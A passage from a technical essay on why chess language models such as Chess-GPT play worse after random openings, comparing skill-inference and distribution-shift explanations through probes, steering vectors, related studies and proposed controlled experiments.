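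A property that a probe can decode from a network's activations can have little effect on the moves the network recommends. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines another chess network, the 270-million-parameter version of the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A linear probe detected pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their king to attack, much better than three baselines: a probe on the board alone, a probe on an untrained network and a probe with random labels. Changing the activations along the pin direction altered the network's evaluation of positions but rarely its recommended move. A change of the same strength along the direction for a broader concept, a king and an attacking piece standing in line, had a larger effect, although the two directions were nearly at right angles.

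The skill probe has been compared with only one of those three baselines, the untrained network. Karvonen's code includes a random-label check, but it assigns the labels to squares of the board, not to players. A board-only baseline for skill would be a classifier that sees only the position at turn 25. If that classifier also got close to 90 percent, the probe might be detecting little more than the state of the board.

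### Checks on the probe

The easiest check would be to run random openings through an untrained network and classify its activations with a skill probe trained on that network. Karvonen's repository contains such a probe for the 8-layer design. If it also labels about 99 percent of the games as low-skill, surface features of the text are enough to produce his result. Labeling nearly 99 percent as high-skill would undermine his result just as much, because it would show that a random opening can push a probe to one side without a learned skill estimate. If a learned skill estimate produced the original result, the labels from the untrained network should be much more mixed.

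Another check is to compare the probe with one trained on random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that random labels may create a trivial task unlike any real one. The comparison would indeed be uninformative here if each game had one random label, because no probe could predict those labels for new games and the control would score about 50 percent.

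Random-label probes would be more useful on the random openings themselves. Each probe is in effect an arbitrary direction in the activations, so an experimenter could train a hundred and see how each divides Karvonen's 4,000 games. If random openings shift the activations far in every direction, most of these probes will also put nearly all the games on one side. If the shift is mainly along the skill direction, as skill inference predicts, the probes should divide the games more evenly.

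*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that would help account for surface features. Its probes predicted which internal states from a model's reasoning would help it answer directly. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by using a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat the ones trained on shuffled labels. For chess, one could shuffle the ratings among games with the same numbers of captures, checks and remaining pieces. A skill probe that still did much better than one trained on the shuffled ratings would be using information beyond those counts.

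The probe's confidence is of little use, because $P(\text{low})$ approaches 1 as the activations move further to the low-skill side, whether or not the probe has seen anything like them. The distance from ordinary activations is more informative. A standard measure is

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation in ordinary games and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary around it. With 512 activations, $D^2$ averages 512 in ordinary games, so $D$ is typically about 23. An arbitrary direction overlaps very little with the skill direction. To move the probe's score by 2.5 standard deviations, an arbitrary shift would typically need a length of about 57 on this scale. If random-opening games turned out to be much closer than that, an arbitrary shift would be a poor explanation of the 99.4 percent. Skill inference predicts that these games lie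 near those of real weak players, apart from differences due to the board. A general breakdown would more likely put them far away in many directions.

A probe with a third class, for random or scrambled games, would not have to label every game as high-skill or low-skill. If it still labelled most random openings as low-skill, that would strongly support skill inference, because the openings would have to look more like weak human games than like noise. If it put them in the third class, the original label would have been partly an artefact of having only two options. But that would not refute skill inference, since a network can represent a game as strange and its players as weak at the same time.

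### Checks on the games

The experimenter could also build games that are strange but well played. At each turn, Stockfish at full strength would identify the moves nearly as good as the best one, and the experimenter would choose the one people play least often. If the probe measures skill, it should label far fewer of these games as low-skill, while a probe that responds to strangeness would still label most of them that way. Only a high-skill result would be decisive, because Chess-GPT learned what strong play looks like from human games and may classify an excellent move that strong players never make as a beginner's move.

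Another test would randomize only one player's moves. The probe estimates White's skill, so White's random moves should affect the estimate more than Black's, which are only indirect evidence. If both players' random moves shifted the estimate equally, the probe would more likely be responding to how unusual the game is.

The most informative check would track the skill estimate after each move once normal play resumes, with a separate probe for each turn. Each random opening would continue twice, once with a strong player and once with a weak one. If the model is inferring skill, the two estimates should slowly separate, and the strong player's should stay low for many turns because good moves only weakly offset the evidence from earlier blunders. If the probe is detecting undefended pieces and exposed kings, the estimate should recover as soon as the strong player fixes those weaknesses.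 If the probe responds only to the strange opening, the estimate should be about the same for both players.

If the two estimates did not separate, the next step would be to train a new probe on these continuations, since the old one may be reading the wrong direction. If the new probe also failed to distinguish the strong player from the weak one, Chess-GPT would probably have stopped estimating skill in a usable way, and its 99.4 percent "low" would be weak evidence about the players it was predicting.

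## What steering recovers, and what it leaves unexplained

Steering, unlike probing, can test whether a low skill estimate causes Chess-GPT's bad moves. If Chess-GPT plays badly after a random opening because it has inferred that the players are weak, pushing its activations towards those from strong players' games should restore some of its strength.

### Making and adding the skill vector

Karvonen computes the skill vector $v$ at each layer by averaging the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, then subtracting the same average over 2,000 games by weak players. Averaging over thousands of games removes most of what is particular to any one game, but it leaves differences between the groups other than skill, such as the openings strong players prefer or the number of pieces they still have at turn 25.

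He added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at several layers, at every character of the game record, including the random moves. Because the addition is the same at every character, it is equivalent to changing a constant term in the layer, so the steered model is an ordinary network with slightly different constants.

The larger model improved most with a factor of 0.1 at layers 11 to 15, and the smaller model with the same factor at layers 4 to 7. Karvonen also subtracted the vector to make the models play worse, which worked best over a wider range of layers, 1 to 15 in the larger model and 3 to 7 in the smaller. The table shows the scores against Stockfish level 0 from 5,000 games per condition, with rating differences calculated from the Elo formula in brackets.

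| Model and start | No steering | Steered towards strong play | Steered towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% (+144) | 72.3% (+167) | 11.9% (−348) |
| 50 million parameters, random opening | 16.7% (−279) | 43.2% (−48) | 5.9% (−481) |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% (−3) | 54.8% (+33) | 5.5% (−494) |
| 25 million parameters, random opening | 15.7% (−292) | 31.3% (−137) | 3.6% (−571) |

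### How much of the loss comes back

The larger model lost 52.9 percentage points because of the random opening, and steering recovered 26.5 of them, or 50 percent. Steering also recovered 232 of the 423 rating points it lost, or 55 percent. For the smaller model, steering recovered 46 percent of the loss in percentage points and 54 percent of the loss in rating points.

These shares compare a steered model with an unsteered one. Steering also helped a little from the normal starting position, so a fairer comparison uses steered models for both the normal start and the random opening. A random opening still lowered the larger steered model's rating by 214 points and the smaller's by 170. By this measure, steering removed 49 percent of the larger model's drop and 41 percent of the smaller's.

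The same vector added 232 rating points after a random opening but only 23 from the normal start. Karvonen thinks ordinary games left little room for improvement because the players in the training data were, on average, stronger than the model. The model was already predicting the moves of players better than itself, so steering it towards even better players added little.

Steering also restored much of the rating gap between the two models. After a random opening, they were only 13 points apart without steering but 89 points apart with it. Skill inference explains this well, since imitating weak players would hide the larger model's extra ability, and steering both toward strong play would reveal it again.

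Steering towards weak play took the larger model to 348 points below Stockfish in ordinary games, lower than a random opening alone took it. If the vector really changes the model's skill estimate, a low estimate is enough to produce a drop as large as the one after random openings. Steering towards weak play also shrank the difference between normal and random openings, to 133 points in the larger model and 77 in the smaller. This makes sense if the two kinds of opening differ partly in the skill estimates they produce, because strong steering in either direction would make those estimates more alike. However, general damage from steering could also shrink the difference, since a badly impaired model would play poorly from any position.

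### Whether the vector corrects a skill estimate

The skill vector added at layers 11 to 15 is the same in every game, so it contains no information about where the pieces are. Any information about the position that the steered model used to find better moves must already have been in the network. The random opening therefore cannot have destroyed the ability behind the 232 points that the larger model regained.

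In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen calls the result "very strong evidence" that the models predict low-skill play after random openings. That goes further than the recovery alone can support, because the vector might work in another way. Suppose a random opening shifts the activations by $d$, and the later layers work badly because they have rarely seen activations like these. The steered activations are then

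$$x' = x + d + \alpha v$$

If $\alpha v$ happens to cancel part of $d$, the activations become more like those produced in training and play improves, even if the model never used $d$ as evidence about the players.

Distribution shift is hard to tell apart from skill inference here, because both predict that a random opening moves the activations towards weak play. Under skill inference, the later layers respond correctly to this change by predicting weaker moves, whereas under distribution shift the change causes them to make errors.

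Ordinary games provide some evidence that the vector does more than restore familiar activations. These games have no unusual shift to cancel, yet steering towards strong play helped both models and steering towards weak play hurt them badly. An arbitrary disturbance should hurt in both directions. The vector therefore seems to be related to playing strength, although the gains were small and the two kinds of steering covered different layers.

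Neither the paper nor the post reports a control with a random vector of the same length. Such controls are common in work on steering; *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, compares each steering vector with five random vectors of matching length. A random vector would probably not have helped Chess-GPT much, since random directions rarely changed the preferred move in Davis and colleagues' chess model. A stricter test would compare the skill vector with another meaningful direction, such as one for how many pieces are left. This comparison matters because in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a related direction had a larger effect than the one for pins.

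Karvonen reports the best result he found for each configuration and does not say whether he measured it on fresh games. This could matter for the small gains but not the large ones. If he had tried 20 settings that all had no effect, the best would still have beaten the true score by about 1.2 percentage points through chance. That is nearly half of the larger model's 2.7-point gain from the normal start, but a small fraction of its 26.5-point gain after random openings.

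He may also have chosen the positive settings based on their results on random openings, as he did with the probe-derived vectors. A setting chosen for ordinary games might have helped more in those games, narrowing the gap between 23 and 232 rating points.

Illegal moves add some uncertainty in the other direction, since even a rate below 2 percent adds up over a game. If steering made illegal moves more common, the 43.2 percent score understates how well the model chose among legal moves. More illegal moves would also make steering towards weak play look more effective than it was.

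Steering can also compensate for a problem without reversing its cause. Random openings leave many pieces undefended, and strong players capture them more reliably than weak ones. Steering the model towards strong play might make it capture them more often even if its original mistakes came from misjudging strange positions. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the model kept much of its ability after the random opening, but weaker evidence that a low skill estimate had made it play worse.

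### The unrecovered half

Steering restored only about half of the performance. Karvonen could not tell whether this was because the models generalise poorly to unfamiliar games or because the intervention brought out less of their ability than a better one could.

His other experiments give some support to each possibility. In the larger model, the skill vector derived from the probe's weights raised the score after random openings to 42.2 percent, almost the same as the 43.2 percent from the averaged activations. None of the more complicated methods he tried, including gradient descent, did better than simple addition. If several methods stop at about the same level, the limit may be in the model.

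In the smaller model, however, the probe's vector reached only 24.7 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the averaged activations. Both are reasonable ways of finding the same direction, but their results differ by 57 rating points. At least in that model, the amount of ability recovered depends a good deal on the method, and a third method might recover more.

The size of the push is another reason to think a better intervention could recover more. The best setting in the larger model added a tenth of the difference between strong and weak games at each of five layers. If that difference is similar across the five layers, then by the last one the pushes add up to about half the distance from an average weak game to an average strong one. Karvonen's probe probably placed random openings well below the average weak game. A push of this size could therefore leave the model predicting a fairly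 weak player, while a larger one might damage the rest of the computation too much.

On the other hand, unusual boards can weaken a model's play by about as many rating points as the steered models still lost. The transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested had no players to imitate, yet its lead over Stockfish level 0 shrank by more than 200 rating points on shuffled starting positions. Chess-GPT could lose a similar amount on the boards that random openings produce, whatever skill level it estimates. The comparison is rough, but it makes distribution shift a plausible explanation for most of the remaining 214 points.

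The share of the drop that skill inference explains could therefore be lower than 55 percent if the vector compensated for other problems, or higher if the vector was a poor way to raise the skill estimate.

### A chess model that receives the rating

A model whose input states the player's rating does not have to infer skill from past moves, so researchers can use it to see what skill-dependent play looks like inside a network when the input is uncorrupted. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Maia-2, which predicts human moves from the board and both players' ratings, without move history. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, the lowest for ratings below 1,100 and the highest for ratings of 2,000 and above.

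Jiao and colleagues used 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds Stockfish's best move at higher ratings. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The board and the network's weights were the same at every rating, so only the stated rating could change the move. They then asked whether the network represents less about the board at low ratings or uses the same information differently.

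The researchers trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board. Most of these concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, while others cover forks, pins and king safety. The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy at every rating. When probes trained at one rating were tested at another, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on average. It was still about 93 percent when probes trained at the highest rating were applied to activations from the lowest.

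The network therefore represented these concepts about as well when it played like a beginner as when it played better. To see whether that information could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which converts the final activations into move probabilities. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts.

They also tried steering with sparse autoencoder features. They amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept and, as a control, random ones. The table gives the share of held-out positions in which the model chose the best move.

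| Stated rating | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer almost eliminated the differences between ratings. Output layers trained only on activations at the highest rating did nearly as well, and still picked the best move in 80.0 percent of positions in the lowest rating band. The information needed to pick the best move must therefore have been present at low ratings, in much the same form as at high ones.

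The 82.8 percent probably overstates how easily strong play can be recovered in general. For each concept, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, for example, the best move is usually to capture it, and an output layer trained on those positions can learn to favour that capture. On positions chosen for other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original in every band but the lowest. The researchers take this as evidence that the recovery depends on specific concepts, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that each layer learned which kind of move to expect.

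Amplifying features is a stricter test because it leaves the output layer unchanged. It still closed about 38 percent of the gap between the lowest and highest bands, while random features closed less than 3 percent. But the researchers chose which features to amplify for each concept, so their intervention included some information about what mattered in the position, unlike Karvonen's skill vector.

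### What Maia-2 can and cannot say about corrupted histories

*Playing Dumb* describes what to expect if a chess model plays worse because it is predicting a weaker player. Facts about the board remain easy to read from the activations, the same probes work at every skill level, and an output layer trained on strong play can find good moves in activations from weak play. Researchers could look for this pattern in Chess-GPT after a corrupted history. They should find it if the model is inferring lower skill, but if the model has lost track of the board, the probes should become less accurate.

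The study does not test corrupted histories, because Maia-2 does not take move history as input. The ratings it was given also all appeared in its training data. The results therefore show that a network can play much worse without losing its information about the board, but not that a random opening has this effect on Chess-GPT.

Maia-2's design also makes stable board information more likely. Part of the network processes the board before the ratings have any influence, and the ratings affect only how later layers combine the results. Chess-GPT has to derive both the board and any estimate of skill from the same list of moves, so a strange history can disturb both.

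Even if a language model's results closely matched Maia-2's, its weaker play could still come from one form of distribution shift, in which the model tracks an unfamiliar board correctly but chooses bad moves. Its concept probes would remain accurate, and retraining the output layer might recover many good moves, as in Maia-2. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, and Jiao and colleagues did not measure whether Maia-2 plans several moves ahead equally well at every rating.

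### Attention depth at different ratings

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined how the stated rating changes which layers matter for a move. It used the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2.

Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ with a mixture of two learned vectors:

$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

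Raising the rating therefore moves Maia-3's input along a straight line, much as steering moves Chess-GPT's activations along the skill vector. Maia-3 learned its line from stated ratings during training, while Karvonen estimated the skill vector after Chess-GPT was trained.

The network has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that passes information between parts of the input, in this case between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the model's raw score for a chosen move changed. He repeated this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500 and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered,

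$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change caused by removing the heads in layer $\ell$, one by one.

His main test moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth for these moves increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece, with the largest increase for knights. It increased at each of the 18 steps for all four kinds of piece. In these tests the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, so the increase did not come from a change in the chosen move.

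One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose, and at 2,500 they accounted for 30 percent of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does a basic calculation for players of all levels, while the deeper heads add more specialised ones at higher ratings.

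As the rating rose, blunders became less probable, but the heads that affected them also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Growing confidence in good moves therefore does not explain the shift. A separate measure that didn't remove any heads gave a similar result for forks.

If a corrupted history makes a model predict weaker players, the important attention heads might shift towards earlier layers, as they do when Maia-3 receives a lower rating. There is no clear reason to expect this shift if the corruption just causes a general breakdown. This would be difficult to test in Chess-GPT, because it uses most of its layers to work out the board position, and a corrupted history could change how much computation that takes. It would be easier in a model that receives both a rating and a move history, since the experimenter could compare the effects of the two inputs in the same network.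 Litman mainly tested a single model size and measured only attention heads, one of the two main components of each layer.

### Reading answers from the middle layers

An earlier method from language tasks looks for correct answers that a network computes and then discards. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models classification tasks with worked examples whose labels were all wrong. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its middle layers, to see what each model would have answered if it had stopped there. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, accuracy with true and false examples was similar until about halfway through the network, when the false examples began to lower it. Switching off the layers after the sixteenth raised average accuracy with false examples from 37.4 to 47.7 percent, compared with 65.5 percent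 for the full model with true examples. Removing five attention heads that copied earlier false labels reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9 percent, while removing five random heads did little. The model had therefore kept some information about the right answer while imitating the errors in its prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern when a single false example appeared among mostly correct ones. Both the true and the false rule could be read from the middle layers, and the models settled on an answer only near the end.

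The equivalent result in Chess-GPT would be that, after a corrupted history, a good move can be read from the middle layers but a bad move replaces it in later layers. This would fit skill inference, especially if steering the late layers towards strong play restored the good move. It would also be evidence against the idea that the model could no longer find the good move.

However, chess networks can discard good moves for reasons other than imitating weak players. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero and finds that the correct move in a puzzle, even an immediate checkmate in some cases, often appears in the middle layers but is missing from the final output. Leela was not trained to imitate people, so imitation cannot explain these discarded moves. Discarded good moves in Chess-GPT would therefore be informative only if they were more common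 after a corrupted history than after an ordinary history leading to the same board.

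## Control conditions that would separate the explanations

Skill inference and distribution shift make many of the same predictions about random openings, because random moves are both weak and unfamiliar to the model. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the model weak but familiar moves and strong but unfamiliar ones. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment in chess. The experiments below are proposals, except where a named study has run all or part of one.

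### Four histories for the same board

The basic experiment would reach the same ordinary position through four move histories, one for each combination of familiar or strange moves and strong or weak moves. The model would then choose the next move. The best move is the same after every history, so any difference in play must come from the history.

Each explanation in its pure form predicts the following:

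| History | Explanation | Move quality | Legal moves | Skill estimate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, strong | Both | Normal | Normal | High | Like strong players' |
| Familiar, weak | Skill inference | Lower | Normal | Low | Like weak players' |
| Familiar, weak | Distribution shift | Normal | Normal | Low, with no effect on play | Like strong players' |
| Strange, strong | Skill inference | Normal | Normal | High | Like strong players' |
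| Strange, strong | Distribution shift | Lower | Fewer if board tracking fails | Unreliable | Unlike people's |
| Strange, weak | Skill inference | Lower | Normal | Low | Like weak players' |
| Strange, weak | Distribution shift | Lower | Fewer if board tracking fails | Unreliable | Unlike people's |

Carlini's same-board experiment compared real games with absurd ones, whose moves were both strange and weak. It included no histories with strange but strong moves, and it didn't sort the real games by how well people had played them.

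If both explanations are partly right, the design can measure how much each contributes. The gap between the two familiar histories measures the effect of weak moves, and the gap between the two strong histories measures the effect of strangeness. If the drop from the familiar, strong history to the strange, weak one is larger than the sum of these gaps, then weak moves do more harm when they are also strange.

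If the model plays worse after strong but unusual moves, skill inference could still explain the drop, because the model might misclassify those moves as a beginner's and then imitate a beginner. The kind of errors it makes would help separate the explanations, since a model imitating beginners should make beginners' mistakes.

An experimenter could use Maia-2 to test whether the language model's errors look human. Maia-2 takes only the board and the players' ratings as input, so a strange move history cannot disrupt its predictions. But *Maia-2* (2024) reports that it predicts people's bad moves less accurately than their good ones, partly because bad moves are more random, so a low probability from Maia-2 doesn't show that an error is inhuman. The experimenter should check whether Maia-2 gives the language model's errors about the same probability as real blunders by weak players.

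Every route in this experiment ends on an ordinary board, so the experiment cannot measure how much the odd boards after a random opening hurt play. Maia-2 could help with that too, because it learned from human games and takes no game history as input. An experimenter could set it to a fixed rating and have it play Stockfish from Karvonen's random-opening boards. Any drop from its usual score would be a rough estimate of how much the boards alone weaken a network of this kind.

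### Building the histories

Real games can supply some of the familiar histories, because strong and weak players sometimes reach the same position. But these shared positions occur only early in a game, because games soon become unique.

For later positions, a program could start from a real game and add detours that return every piece to its square. For a familiar, weak history, White might put a knight where a pawn can take it, and Black might miss the capture and move a bishop instead. Both players then move their pieces back. For a strange, strong history, both sides might move a knight out and back when Stockfish's evaluation indicates that this loses almost nothing, even though strong players rarely waste time this way. Proof games and random moves can supply the strange, weak histories.

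All four routes need the same castling rights. They also need the same number of moves, since longer games can be harder to track. Walker and Lyons controlled for length by cutting random games to the lengths of human ones. For a model that reads PGN one character at a time, the routes should also have the same number of characters.

The model's own probabilities give a measure of how strange a history is. Its average surprise over $n$ moves is

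$$S(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(m_i \mid m_1, \dots, m_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the move played. Surprise also depends on skill, however. Zhong and colleagues estimated players' skill by finding which rating group's model was least surprised by their moves. A blunder that is common among beginners might surprise a model trained mostly on better players, even though it is a familiar human move.

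One solution is to measure surprise with several models, each trained on players of a different strength. If $S_g(h)$ is the surprise of history $h$ under the model for group $g$, the lowest value, $\min_g S_g(h)$, measures strangeness, because a history with high surprise under every model is unlike any group's play. The differences between these values measure the evidence about skill.

Suitable models for the weaker groups already exist. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games, with player ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Like Chess-GPT, the models read PGN with a 32-character vocabulary, and they never receive the players' ratings. For the strongest group, an experimenter could use the models that Frisoni and colleagues trained on grandmasters' games with the same vocabulary.

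Surprise may not predict how much a history harms play. In one of Balogh and Jelasity's tests, White always played the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model failed less often in these games than when White moved at random: 16.5 percent of games versus 24.4 percent after 20 random half-moves, and 37.4 percent versus 49.5 percent after 60. This may be because the games with low-probability moves ended sooner and gave the model fewer chances to fail.

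Weak moves will usually be somewhat more surprising than strong ones, whatever the method. The experimenter could therefore generate many histories for each board, score each history by how surprising its moves are and how much they lose according to Stockfish, and estimate the two effects together.

### How many positions the experiment needs

Suppose the model finds a good move in 50 percent of positions after one history and 45 percent after another. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of positions needed in each condition is

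$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

or about 1,600 with a small margin. These should come from different games, because positions from the same game are not independent.

The formula assumes that each condition uses different positions. Here, every board appears with all four histories, so the comparison is paired, and only boards where the model succeeds after one history and fails after the other carry information. If $d$ is the share of such boards, the number needed is about

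$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

About 630 boards are enough if $d$ is 20 percent, and about 310 if $d$ is 10 percent. Testing whether weak moves do 5 points more harm when they are strange requires more boards, because the test compares two differences. Without pairing, it needs about 3,100 positions per condition.

Carlini had several thousand puzzles, so experiments of this size are practical. Detecting an effect as large as his would take far fewer. About 55 positions per condition would be enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 50 to 25 percent.

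Testing 1,600 positions per condition is enough to detect a fall in the share of legal moves from 99.8 to 99.0 percent. A fall of that size can make a model lose many games.

### Keeping illegal moves separate from bad ones

In full games, the rule for illegal moves can greatly change a model's score. Frisoni and colleagues tested Karvonen's larger model against Stockfish level 0 with the same limit of 100,000 positions per move, but they counted a single illegal move as a loss. The model scored 54.1 percent, compared with Karvonen's 69.6 percent. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but the strict rule probably explains much of the gap.

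Constrained decoding avoids the problem by letting the model choose only among legal moves. When Frisoni and colleagues tried this with their five best grandmaster models, the average score rose from 64.1 to 77.1 percent. Nobody appears to have tried it after random openings. If it removed most of Chess-GPT's drop there, most of that drop would be due to illegal moves, which skill inference doesn't predict. Any remaining drop would come from worse legal moves, which fits either explanation.

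The method of picking moves should also stay the same across conditions, because it can affect playing strength. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly move selection favours the most probable moves. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues compare the gains to a majority vote, in which the mistakes of individual players cancel out.

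If a random opening makes Chess-GPT predict the moves of weak players, sampling at a low temperature should recover some of the lost strength. The remaining loss would come from positions where a bad move has become the most probable one, either because most weak players choose it or because the model represents the board incorrectly.

Sampling can also produce more illegal moves. When Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model sampled from its four most probable options at each step instead of always taking the top one, its failure rate against an opponent playing random moves as White rose from 10.7 to 24.6 percent.

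### Increasing the number of blunders

If skill inference is right, play should level off near the strength of the weakest players in the training data as the number of blunders in the game history rises. Under distribution shift, it could keep getting worse.

Balogh and Jelasity have run the closest chess experiment, and their model's failures kept rising as random openings grew from 20 to 60 half-moves. But they counted failures instead of measuring move quality, and the longer openings contained both more random moves and more moves in total. A better test would fix the opening at 40 half-moves and make 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 of them random.

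The choice of opponent also matters. If a model already scores 5 percent against Stockfish, its score can't fall much further and would level off under either explanation. Using weaker opponents or measuring the quality of each move directly would avoid this problem.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind outside chess in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured how often it updated the total correctly at turn 100.

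Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. With an error-free history of the same length, accuracy was higher but still below its level at turn 1, so length also had an effect. The largest models tested were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as errors were added.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the text in the most likely way and drifted towards a "personality" that makes errors, which is close to skill inference. However, a list of wrong sums is also unusual text, so the experiment does not rule out distribution shift.

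Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without such reasoning, removing the history reduced the problem. Chess-GPT can't be tested this way, because the game history is its only source for the position.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments like this have no environment separate from the history, so they cannot distinguish the effects of a bad record from those of a bad situation. In chess, the same-board design separates the two. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text while models kept a written counter, and found that the blocks hurt the counter far more than they hurt the processing at each step. A chess experiment should likewise measure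 board tracking separately from move choice, because a corrupted history may damage one more than the other.

### Good moves after the blunders

Another test would add 10, 30 or 90 good moves by both sides after the blunders. If the model is inferring skill, its play should recover slowly. In the earlier example, about 30 good moves offset two blunders and about 90 offset five.

If the model has misplaced a piece in its internal board, recovery should be more abrupt. The error could last until a later move reveals what is on that square, and good moves elsewhere would not correct it. Researchers could use a board probe to check whether the model's play improves just as its internal board becomes correct.

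Each of these games needs a blunder-free comparison game of the same length that ends in the same position. Otherwise, changes that happen in any chess game could look like recovery. For example, Tarun Kumar S found that the version of Otter without history predicted 44.0 percent of human moves in the first 30 half-moves of a game, but 54.0 percent after the first 80.

The experimenter could also vary when the blunders happen. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from every move, and the result is the same in any order. If the model is estimating a fixed level of skill, two blunders followed by 30 good moves should affect its play about as much as 30 good moves followed by the same two blunders. If only recent blunders hurt its play, it may be responding to something temporary, such as a player being upset or not taking the game seriously.

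### Blunders by one player

If only one player blunders, skill inference predicts that the model will play worse when it chooses moves for that player than when it chooses moves for the opponent. The opponent should also seem weaker than before, but less so. In the earlier example, the odds of being weak were 12.6 to 1 for the player who blundered and 5.3 to 1 for the opponent.

If the model infers skill from the game record, it would be expected to play worse for a player who has blundered than for the opponent. Distribution shift gives no clear reason for this difference, because a strange move is equally strange whichever player the model continues for. An experimenter could give the model one game record and ask for the next move by the player who blundered, then extend the record by one half-move and ask for the opponent's. Comparison games without blunders would show how well the model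 normally plays in each position.

The detours described above don't work for this test, because if White leaves a knight where a pawn can take it and Black doesn't take it, Black has blundered too. The opponent has to punish the mistake, which changes the board. The comparison games therefore need to reach the same boards by sensible moves, for instance through a sound piece sacrifice.

In Balogh and Jelasity's tests, only White made random moves after the opening and the model always played Black, so they could not compare its play as White with its play as Black.

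### A high rating that contradicts the moves

A PGN file can list the players' ratings before the moves. Carlini's prompts named players rated 2900 and 2800, but he did not test the effect of removing or changing the ratings. A full test would combine high, low and missing ratings with both strong and weak game histories.

Under skill inference, a high rating should help after a few blunders but not after many. In the earlier example, suppose the stated rating makes a strong player 100 times as likely as a weak one before the game starts:

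| History of ten moves | Odds, weak to strong, with no rating | Odds with the high rating | Predicted blunder rate with the high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blunders | 12.6 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 blunders | about 2,000 to 1 | about 20 to 1 | 9.6% |

If the drop comes from lost pieces on the internal board, the rating should make little difference after either history.

However, a high rating followed by absurd moves is itself unusual. In real games, it may mean that two strong players are joking, as with the Bongcloud. If a high rating failed to restore good play, this would count against the explanation that the model infers low ability, but the model could still be inferring something else about the players, such as that they are joking.

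Chess-GPT never saw ratings in training, so this test needs another model. Maia-3 is a good candidate because it receives the players' ratings, the current board and, in some versions, earlier boards. Monroe and colleagues varied how many earlier boards it received, but always used real ones. An experimenter could replace the earlier boards with a strange sequence and leave the ratings and current board unchanged. If play got much worse, it would be hard to explain the drop by saying that the model had lost track of the board or didn't know the players' ratings.

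### Changing the training data

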